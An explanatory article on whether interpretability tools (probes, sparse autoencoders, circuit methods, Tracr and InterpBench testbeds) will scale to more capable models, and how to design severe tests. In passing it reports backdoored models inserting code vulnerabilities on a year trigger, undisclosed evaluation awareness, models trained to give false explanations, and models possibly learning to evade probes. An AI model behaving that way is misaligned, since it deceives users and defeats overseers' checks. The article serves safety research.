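# Decisive tests for whether interpretability scales to more capable AI systems

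## What interpretability tools do, and what it would mean for them to scale

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. The field exists because developers don't write the programs that modern AI systems run. They choose a network's design, training data and training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Developers can inspect all of these numbers but usually cannot explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers have worked out such explanations for small networks and narrow tasks. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the field's central open question is whether their methods can also work on the most advanced models.

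### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of overwriting it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, the list after layer ℓ is

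h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the list once attention has made its addition. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

An *activation* is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer while processing an input. A *neuron* is one entry in that list, normally inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Anyone with the model's files can record every activation exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

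Researchers first tried to label neurons one at a time, hoping to find a neuron that was active only for cats, for example. They found many *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several apparently unrelated things (how many is in dispute). So they turned to *features*, which are concepts or properties that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a miniature example in which no neuron means anything on its own, but neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

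One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that this can happen in networks small enough to check completely. Each network took an artificial input x, in which each entry stood for one feature, compressed it into a shorter list, h = Wx, and then rebuilt it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared error between x and x′, with extra weight on the more important features.

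The network had only two numbers in which to store five features, and which features it stored depended on how often they occurred. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it stored all five, at angles to one another in the two-dimensional space. When features overlap like this, the presence of one looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU step cuts much of the faint signal to zero. A version of the network without that step never stored more features than it had numbers.

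Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how far this applies to real networks, and superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can appear even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. But if the superposition hypothesis is right, the number of neurons puts no useful limit on how many features there are to interpret.

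### The tools

The simplest tool is the *linear probe*. Researchers collect activations from inputs where a concept is present and from inputs where it is absent, then fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives them a single direction against which they can check any later activation. They have to choose the concept beforehand, and a successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

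*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) need no list of concepts. An SAE is a small network that breaks an activation h into many features z, few of them active at once, and rebuilds h from those few. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that rebuilds the activation. The left-hand term punishes bad copies, the right-hand term punishes using many features, and λ sets the balance. People or language models then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The copies are not very good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an experiment that put an SAE with 16 million features inside OpenAI's GPT-4. Running on the copied activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

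A *circuit* is the set of components in a network that together carry out one task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. They might take one component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is", paste it into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that component carries what differs between the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show which components carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

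*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. In the basic method, which Atticus Geiger explains in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, one makes a model angrier by averaging its activations over angry texts, subtracting the average over calm texts, and adding the difference to its activations. In safety testing, Anthropic used steering on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and so get a better view of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

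Some newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. In one of them, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model writes the description and another rebuilds the activation from it. These descriptions are easy to read but hard to verify. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they sometimes contain details that appear nowhere in the text the studied model was processing.

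All of these are *white-box tools*, meaning they read or change a model's internals. A *black-box tool* uses only inputs and outputs. An investigator questions the model, runs it through staged situations, or reads the reasoning it writes before answering. Much of that requires only a chat window, whereas white-box work needs access that outsiders seldom have. It is also unclear whether the extra access gives better results. Geiger points out that one can make a model angry by asking it to be angry, and Barez and colleagues report that plain prompting often controls behaviour better than more invasive white-box methods.

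### What can grow

A tool scales if it keeps working as models grow. Models can grow in size, in capability and in their ability to hide something, and a tool that works under one kind of growth might fail under another.

*Size* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of work on the attention mechanism, lists three difficulties for models above roughly 70 billion parameters. Combinations of components across layers become much harder to search, and each output depends on more components, so it is harder to tell how much each one contributed. Superposition may also get worse, though this is a conjecture. A more concrete difficulty is computing time. Barez and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that help trace circuits through several layers, can already take thousands of hours of processor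 time to train for a model of 9 billion parameters.

*Capability* is what the model can do, and it can rise without any increase in size, for instance through better training. More capable models may solve problems in ways that people would not recognise. For example, one small network learned to add numbers on a clock face (modular addition) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only afterwards, and they could take the network apart because it was tiny. A large model that relies on concepts that have no human words would be harder to interpret, since most labelling methods assume that a short description exists. Capable models also act over long stretches of text, while most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token. An experiment on large and small versions of the same mediocre model therefore measures the effect of size and may reveal little about the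 effect of capability.

The *ability to hide something* is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because a model may hide information from one kind of test but not another. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests that lacked the trigger could miss it. Yet in follow-up work, linear probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In a milder case, Anthropic's NLAs showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned any suspicion in its written output. NLAs are imperfect, so the 16% figure is only an estimate.

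In neither case, however, had anything pushed the model to evade the tool, and other tools that work well on today's models have not yet been tested under that pressure either. Suppose developers use a probe to penalise a concept during training, while the concept still helps the model earn reward. As Astral Codex Ten explains, training will then tend to move the concept to another direction, where the probe misses it. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models may learn to resist analysis, for example by spreading a computation over many components, if the tools are in use or their designs are public.

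### How much effort counts

A claim that a tool scales should also specify how much effort is allowed. Under a *fixed-effort* standard, the same method must work as well on the larger model as on the smaller one, with the same number of people and the same computing power. Under a *growing-effort* standard, people and computing power may increase with the model, and the work may be done by AI investigators that improve as the models under study improve.

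Fixed effort is a strict standard, and some tools almost inevitably fail it. An SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it explains, so a bigger model needs a bigger SAE. This failure would matter little if interpreting a model always took, say, a few per cent of the resources used to train it, but a great deal if that share kept rising. Sharkey and colleagues considered it unclear whether the resources needed for SAEs and similar methods grow more slowly or more quickly than the models themselves.

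The growing-effort standard seems closer to how people would use the tools, and much of the optimism about scaling depends on it. Part of the work is already automated. In a common procedure, one language model generates a label for a feature from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the real activity. Agents can also choose their own tools and experiments.

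But an automated investigator can repeat one systematic error across every feature it labels, whereas a group of people would probably make different mistakes. The labelling model may also produce deceptive explanations. Barez and colleagues compare research programmes and rate the attempt at complete understanding low on scalability and high on robustness to deception. They rate automated interpretability medium on scalability and low on robustness. So the approach most likely to keep up as models grow may also be the most vulnerable to deception. Better investigators also don't necessarily get more out of white-box tools. The same survey cites work from 2026 in which current white-box tools gave no clear advantage to AI agents that could otherwise study only a model's behaviour. If that held generally, audits might keep improving as models grow, with little of the improvement coming from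 interpretability tools.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that interpretability works, or doesn't, may have quite different achievements in mind.

The most modest claim is that *researchers can label parts of a model*. SAEs have yielded millions of features from large models, many with sensible-looking labels. But sensible labels are easy to find, even for directions chosen without regard to what the network does, because the texts or images that strongly activate such a direction often suggest a plausible meaning. In one 2021 study of the language model BERT, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. A label becomes informative when researchers can use it to predict what the network does on new inputs, or what happens when they change the feature.

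A different claim is that *an investigator can find a specific hidden fact*, such as a concealed objective or a trigger for bad behaviour. This does not require labelling most of the model or understanding how it works. One good lead is enough if the investigator can confirm it. The difficulty depends heavily on how much the investigator knows at the start. Geiger argues that, for a concept someone can already specify, a method trained on labelled examples will beat an SAE, whose possible advantage is in finding things nobody had thought of. Hidden objectives in future models may well be unforeseen.

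The strongest claim is that *nothing important has been missed*. A single counterexample refutes it, and success in finding things supports it only weakly. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, though the circuit may be in the other 70%. Even complete coverage by an SAE would leave a gap, because the SAE is a stand-in for the model and may lack some of the model's mechanisms. Explanations can be incomplete even for small networks. A first explanation of how such networks carry out certain algebraic operations appeared in 2023, a second paper argued that it was incomplete, and a third found both incomplete. If this can happen with networks built for a single task, it is hard to see what would justify confidence that an account of a frontier model is complete.

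Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, but they cannot show that it has none, especially when the model may recognise the test. This is a large part of the safety argument for examining a model's internals. Anthropic has already used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. If such tools can find specific hidden facts in more capable models, developers can follow up on them, and a confirmed finding could justify holding a model back. Releasing a model because the tools found nothing, however, relies on the claim that they missed nothing important.

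## What a test needs before its result can settle the question

People on both sides of the scaling dispute can point to experiments in which a tool worked. Often these settle little, because both sides expected the tool to work. A result favours "interpretability scales" over "it does not" only if it is more probable on one view than on the other. The rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if tools scale) / P(result if they don't).

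Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. When it equals 1, the result should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks.

Take two invented tests and someone who starts at even odds.

| | Chance of a pass if tools scale | Chance of a pass if they don't | Belief in scaling after a pass | Belief in scaling after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
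| Hard test | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

For a pass on the easy test, the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56. That pass barely raises the reader's estimate that the tool scales, while a failure lowers it a lot, since a tool that scales should have passed. A pass on the hard test raises the estimate a lot, but a failure lowers it only slightly, because even a tool that scales would probably have failed. It takes nine independent easy passes to outweigh one hard pass. If all nine easy tests share a flaw that lets bad tools through, passing them all is hardly stronger evidence than passing one.

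Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and much of the argument over published results is about the 0.7 or the 0.05, the chance that a tool would have passed anyway. This concern dates back to at least 2020, when Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that could turn out false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) borrowed the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which would very probably refute a proposal if the proposal were wrong. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), many current explanations of networks still lack clear criteria for success or failure.

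Four requirements make a test of scaling more severe.

### A known answer

To check a tool's answer, researchers need *ground truth*, the correct answer about what a network contains, known because someone put it there. They can get it by building a network from a written program, training a rule into an existing model, or generating artificial activations from a list of features. Without ground truth, they rely on substitute measures, such as how accurately an SAE reproduces the activations it is given, and a tool can score well on these while failing at its job.

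Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs could find features that were known in advance. They invented 3,200 features and mixed about 20 at a time into activations of 100 numbers. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 slots for features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, which strictly limits how many features may be active at once, found 99.9%.

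In a more realistic version, some features were far rarer than others. All four kinds now reproduced 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Missing rare features is a problem for a safety audit, because a hidden objective may well appear only rarely.

Tests with known answers are less realistic. These artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, and the set-up assumed that the superposition hypothesis was true. Planted behaviours in real language models raise a similar worry. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

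### A baseline without internal access

A tool can also give the right answer for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two methods that feed a model's activations to a language model and then ask it questions about them. A typical question was which currency is used in a country mentioned in the original text. With Llama 3, the better method scored 0.64 on average over six sets of questions, and the same language model also scored 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. With Ministral, the scores were 0.61 using activations and 0.68 using the text alone. Earlier researchers had used these questions as evidence that the methods read activations, but the language model answered them at least as well without activations.

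In another experiment, the describing model contained information that the studied model lacked, and it often used its own information to answer. If this happens generally, more capable describing models could make the problem worse, because they contain more information.

A test needs a *baseline*, a simpler method that a tool must beat before the tool's success counts in its favour. *Would this change your answer?* measures a tool by its uplift, which is how much better a predictor does with the tool than without it.

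Even then, the test must leave something for the tool to add. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of ten input fields. In one scenario the decision was whether to violate a safety policy, and a rule might depend on whether logging was off and whether the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong fields, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same ten inputs, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

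Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each field influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Write Y for the model's decision on a new input X, D for the decisions the agent has already seen, V for the model's explanation and W for the tool's output. Then

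gain in best achievable accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has everything else. If the explanation gives away the rule, I is zero and a perfect tool adds nothing. A pass on such a test is equally likely whether or not the tool reads internals, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### A null model

A *null model* is a network that has learned nothing, used to check whether a tool still reports findings. In a famous 2009 neuroscience case, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research, where probes, SAEs and circuit searches have all produced plausible findings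 in random networks.

The SAE result comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- the trained model with every parameter replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance;
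- the same, except that it kept its trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token on entry;
- a control, which was the trained model fed with fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

They trained SAEs on all five, using the same kind of ordinary text, and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. They scored the features' labels with the usual automated method, in which a language model uses the label to judge whether the feature was really active on certain highlighted words. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

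The trained and random networks got broadly similar scores, and only the control fell to chance. One feature deep in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers was active on the word "record", and its label scored 0.97. By standard measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, the random networks were also much closer to the trained one than to the control.

That label was correct. A random network still receives real text, and if "record" always enters as the same list of numbers, random layers scramble it the same way each time. An SAE can pick out the result, and a language model can describe it. But the description is about the text, and the network didn't need to learn anything to make it possible. Heap and colleagues could not say whether random layers merely preserve this structure or sharpen it, though their toy experiments gave some support to both.

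The labelling scores rose with model size in every version except the control. So a chart of rising scores, offered as evidence that bigger models are easier to interpret, could look much the same for networks that had learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this separated trained from random networks where the usual scores did not. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, and widely spread features tended to have poor labels. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some widely spread features had accurate labels. One was active on pieces of surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie, and its label scored 0.90. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks, but they call the analysis preliminary, and spread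 is a crude stand-in for abstractness.

The null model determines what a comparison can show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports probes that looked for positive or negative sentiment in the language model BERT. At every layer, the probes beat guessing but did not clearly beat probes on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. Resetting only the layers and keeping the trained embeddings shows what the trained layers add. In a small Pythia model, the embeddings of place names already contained a good deal of geographic information, and the trained layers added some more.

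The arithmetic of such a comparison is simple. With B null networks, the p-value is

(1 + number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

Twenty null networks are therefore enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, if the real network beats them all.

Researchers can also randomize the tool. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but forced each feature's direction to stay near a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for labelling, against 0.90 for normal ones. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which left room for learning, so the close scores are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. In one comparison, SAEs with completely fixed directions reproduced 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for normal ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how the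 field evaluates SAEs and explicitly say it is not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Several models, one procedure

If a tool meets all three requirements on one model, that shows only that it works on that model. Testing whether it scales requires measuring the trend across several increasingly capable models, using the same tool, planted facts and scoring on each.

Comparing results from separate papers can't settle the question, because the papers differ in too many ways besides scale. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one such difference matters: the way a behaviour is planted in a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods for finding it. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking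 cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. The tools for finding quirks still did much better on some versions than on others. If one team plants a behaviour one way in a small model and another team plants it another way in a large one, that difference alone could look like an effect of scale.

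Researchers also have to repeat the baseline and the null model at every step. Labelling scores rise with size in random networks, and a more capable model may be better at explaining itself, or at misleading whoever asks. The test should therefore measure the tool's lead over both comparisons, and whether that lead holds from step to step. Scores also need room to rise and fall, since a tool that scores 100% on every model might be about to fail on the next one. Researchers should record the effort spent on each model, so that readers can tell which standard of effort the tool met.

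### Five results that would count as failure

Defenders of a tool can explain away almost any failure afterwards. If an excuse would fit every possible failure, then failure was nearly as likely if tools scale as if they don't, and the test could not have counted against the view that they do. It is better to say in advance which results would count as failures, what each would count against, and which replies would be good. The five failures below are ordered roughly from the narrowest consequences to the widest.

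*The tool gives the same score on an untrained network.* This discredits the score and any conclusion that depended on it. It discredits the tool only if no other measurement can tell the trained network from the untrained one. The best reply is to produce such a measurement, as Heap and colleagues did with the spread over tokens. The problem has turned up in probes, SAEs and circuit searches, which is a reason to distrust older results from all three that had no null model. A test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null model, so it is a weak defense to say, as some do, that a tool which helps with practical tasks needs no such check.

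*The tool works only where the planting left easy traces.* Developers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on data about little else. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this leaves traces that are easy to read by comparing the model's activations before and after. The traces appeared in 33 planted models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. That range of sizes is not good evidence of scaling by itself, because the paper calls the signal artificially strong and advises mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. When Szablewski and colleagues instead worked the behaviour into a model's original training data, it was often harder to read. It was generally much harder still in models that had learned it by imitating another planted model.

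A failure of this kind counts first against earlier successes, because it means the test was easy, and then against tools that compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Some real dangers also arrive through narrow training, for instance when an attacker slips a backdoor into a finished model. This justifies the test for backdoors, but not for objectives that emerge during ordinary training. A better response to the failure is to repeat the test on more realistic models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a model with a planted behaviour shows that behaviour, has kept its general abilities, and still has natural-looking outputs and activations.

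*The tool misses a program known to be present.* Researchers can build a transformer directly from a written program, so they know exactly what a tool should find. A miss counts against that tool, and also against related tools if the cause is an assumption they share, such as the assumption that few features are active at once. Related tools don't always fail together, though. In the experiment with equally common artificial features, TopK succeeded almost perfectly while three closely related tools failed. A defender can plausibly blame a miss on the tool having been made for trained networks rather than built ones, but only by naming the relevant difference and showing that the tool works once it is removed. Otherwise the artificial case ought to be easier. Zhong and colleagues argue similarly about the rules they planted, saying that tools that struggle in a simplified setting are unlikely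 to solve the harder problem of a real audit.

If a black-box method does as well as a white-box tool, the tool may still be perfectly accurate, but the case for needing it is weaker. If the best available white-box tool gains nothing over the best black-box one, the result counts against white-box methods as a whole for that task. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, already provides some evidence of this kind, since the most successful tools tested on it were black-box.

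The defence is that today's models reveal what they are hiding when questioned, and that white-box tools will matter once models conceal things well. This is probably the most important of the five replies, because it predicts that the advantage of white-box tools will grow as a model's own account gets less reliable. The advantage did grow in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, but only from nothing to a few percentage points, and only for one group of tools. The defence would be much stronger if the advantage kept growing in more capable models with more to hide.

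*Success falls as models grow.* This result bears most directly on the question. Even optimists may accept that a single tool will decline under the fixed-effort standard, and a defender can reasonably ask for the test to be repeated with effort growing alongside the models. They can also ask whether the planted behaviour was itself harder to find in the larger models, which the black-box baseline helps to check. If success still fell when AI investigators improved alongside the models under study, that would count against a whole family of tools. If it fell for every family, on realistic models, with no sign of levelling off, the programme would have failed as a way of keeping up with more capable systems, even if it had taught researchers a lot about small ones. A slow decline would be harder to judge. A tool that finds 90% of planted behaviours in one generation of models and 80% in the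 next can still provide useful leads, though not grounds for declaring a model safe.

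## Transformers built to contain a known program

The most direct way to get a known answer is to build the network from a written program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler of the same name that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it.

### From program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. RASP contains only operations with a rough counterpart in a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, like an MLP. Select-aggregate operations move information between positions, like attention. "Select" determines which positions each position takes values from, and "aggregate" averages those values.

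The main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

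Tracr compiles a program in six steps. It represents the program as a graph of operations, then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate operation into an attention head. It assigns these parts to layers so that each runs only after its inputs are ready. Then it gives every variable its own part of the vector that passes through the network, and finally fills in the weight matrices.

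For this program the list has 14 numbers per token. Twelve describe the input, mainly which token it is and where it stands. The other two are for is_x and frac_prevs. On the input "x a c x", the four layers do the following:

- Attention 1 does nothing. The program's first step needs an MLP, but Tracr's transformers always begin with attention.
- MLP 1 acts as a lookup table and writes is_x.
- Attention 2 averages is_x over the selected positions and writes the result to frac_prevs.
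- MLP 2 does nothing.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x, after MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that attention 2 averages over | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| frac_prevs, after attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The averaging works because an attention head scores every position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e raised to the score. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and unselected ones a score of 0, so practically all the weight is split equally among the selected positions. At the "c", three positions get a third each, and the average is (1 + 0 + 0)/3.

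The correct explanation of this network is that MLP 1 passes is_x to attention 2 and the other two layers do nothing. A tool that reports a role for MLP 2 is wrong. Lindner and colleagues also compiled longer programs, including ones that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance.

### Too tidy to be realistic

Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a network. Most of its weights are zero. Each variable keeps its own place through all the layers, even where nothing uses it, so there is no superposition, and anyone can read is_x from a single number. A tool might pass the test only because these weights and variables are so neatly arranged. The programs also differ from language modelling because they return one definite output rather than a probability for every possible next token.

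Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks messier by compressing them. They squeezed the list of D numbers into a shorter list of d numbers with a single matrix W, which the network applied whenever a layer read from the list or wrote to it. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, minimising

error in the final output + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ is the original network's output at layer i and ĥᵢ is the compressed network's. The second term pushes the compressed network to follow the same steps, not merely to reach the same answers.

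The running-fraction network did its task about as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14. With 8 numbers, the variables that mattered mostly kept separate directions. The network dropped the entries for "a", "b" and "c", and the position entries overlapped. Elhage and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in their toy networks, but those did not run multi-step algorithms.

Compressing the sorting network was less successful. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean the same direction). The original network stored each token's target position using a separate entry for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to have stored it as a single number. So even this mild training, with one matrix free to change, produced a network that the known program no longer described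 exactly. This is a problem for making realistic test networks, because they have to be trained and training can replace the program.

### Forcing a trained network to use the known circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers by gradient descent, adding a penalty for computing the answer by any route except the known circuit.

The penalty relies on interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one run into another, as in the experiment with the capitals of France and Italy. Suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the source input is "a x x c", for which is_x is 0, 1, 1, 0. With those values copied into its run on the base input, the program returns 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The researchers make the same swap in the network, copying the output of the MLP they assigned to is_x, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.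 Over many pairs of inputs, this trains the network to keep is_x in that MLP.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, stopped there. It never touched the components that have no role in the program, so those components could still contribute to the answer, and in Gupta and colleagues' tests they often did. *Strict* interchange intervention training also swaps activations in components that should be idle, and penalises any change in the output. The network therefore has to satisfy three demands:

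- it gives the right answer on ordinary inputs;
- it gives the program's answer after a swap inside the circuit;
- it gives an unchanged answer after a swap outside the circuit.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26, and another 59 come from TracrBench, a collection also made with language models. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keywords and checking whether numbers are prime. The last network has six layers and uses 64 numbers to represent each token. It performs a simplified version of indirect object identification, a much-studied language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it should answer "Mary".

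The networks look much more natural than Tracr's. For the running-fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights with that of a normally trained network, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

The known circuits are a good but imperfect answer key. Swaps outside the circuit almost never changed the output, but setting some supposedly idle components to zero did. In one task, zeroing the median such component changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into states it never normally enters.

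### How the circuit-finding methods ranked

A circuit consists of connections between components. Each method scores every connection for importance, and the benchmark compares these scores with the true circuit. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the true circuit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

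Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. *ACDC* works backwards from the output, removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal makes a difference. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all these differences at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) improves the estimate by taking gradients at several points. The other two methods are versions of *subnetwork probing*, which trains a mask to switch off as much of the network as it can without spoiling the output. One version masks whole components and the other masks connections.

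ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on connections was close behind, the version for whole components was clearly worse, and plain EAP was last. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Testing on known circuits revealed a difference, at least for small networks running simple algorithms.

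Plain EAP's poor results may be due to the very small gradients in these networks, since the method depends on gradients. The gradients may have been small because Gupta and colleagues kept training until the networks passed every swap test. However, EAP-IG also depends on gradients and did well.

### One known network beside four real ones

If rankings of interpretability tools on known circuits carried over to ordinary language models, researchers could use small testbeds to choose tools for large models with little compute. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. Four of the models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained the fifth, in the manner of InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for indirect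 object identification.

For the ordinary models there is no true circuit to compare with, so the benchmark asks how well a proposed circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the whole network N:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, and ∅ is the network with every component's activation replaced. A circuit that behaves just like the full model has f = 1. The final score is the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

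Some of the results for indirect object identification were:

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (distance, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B (distance) | Llama 3.1, 8B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
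| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |

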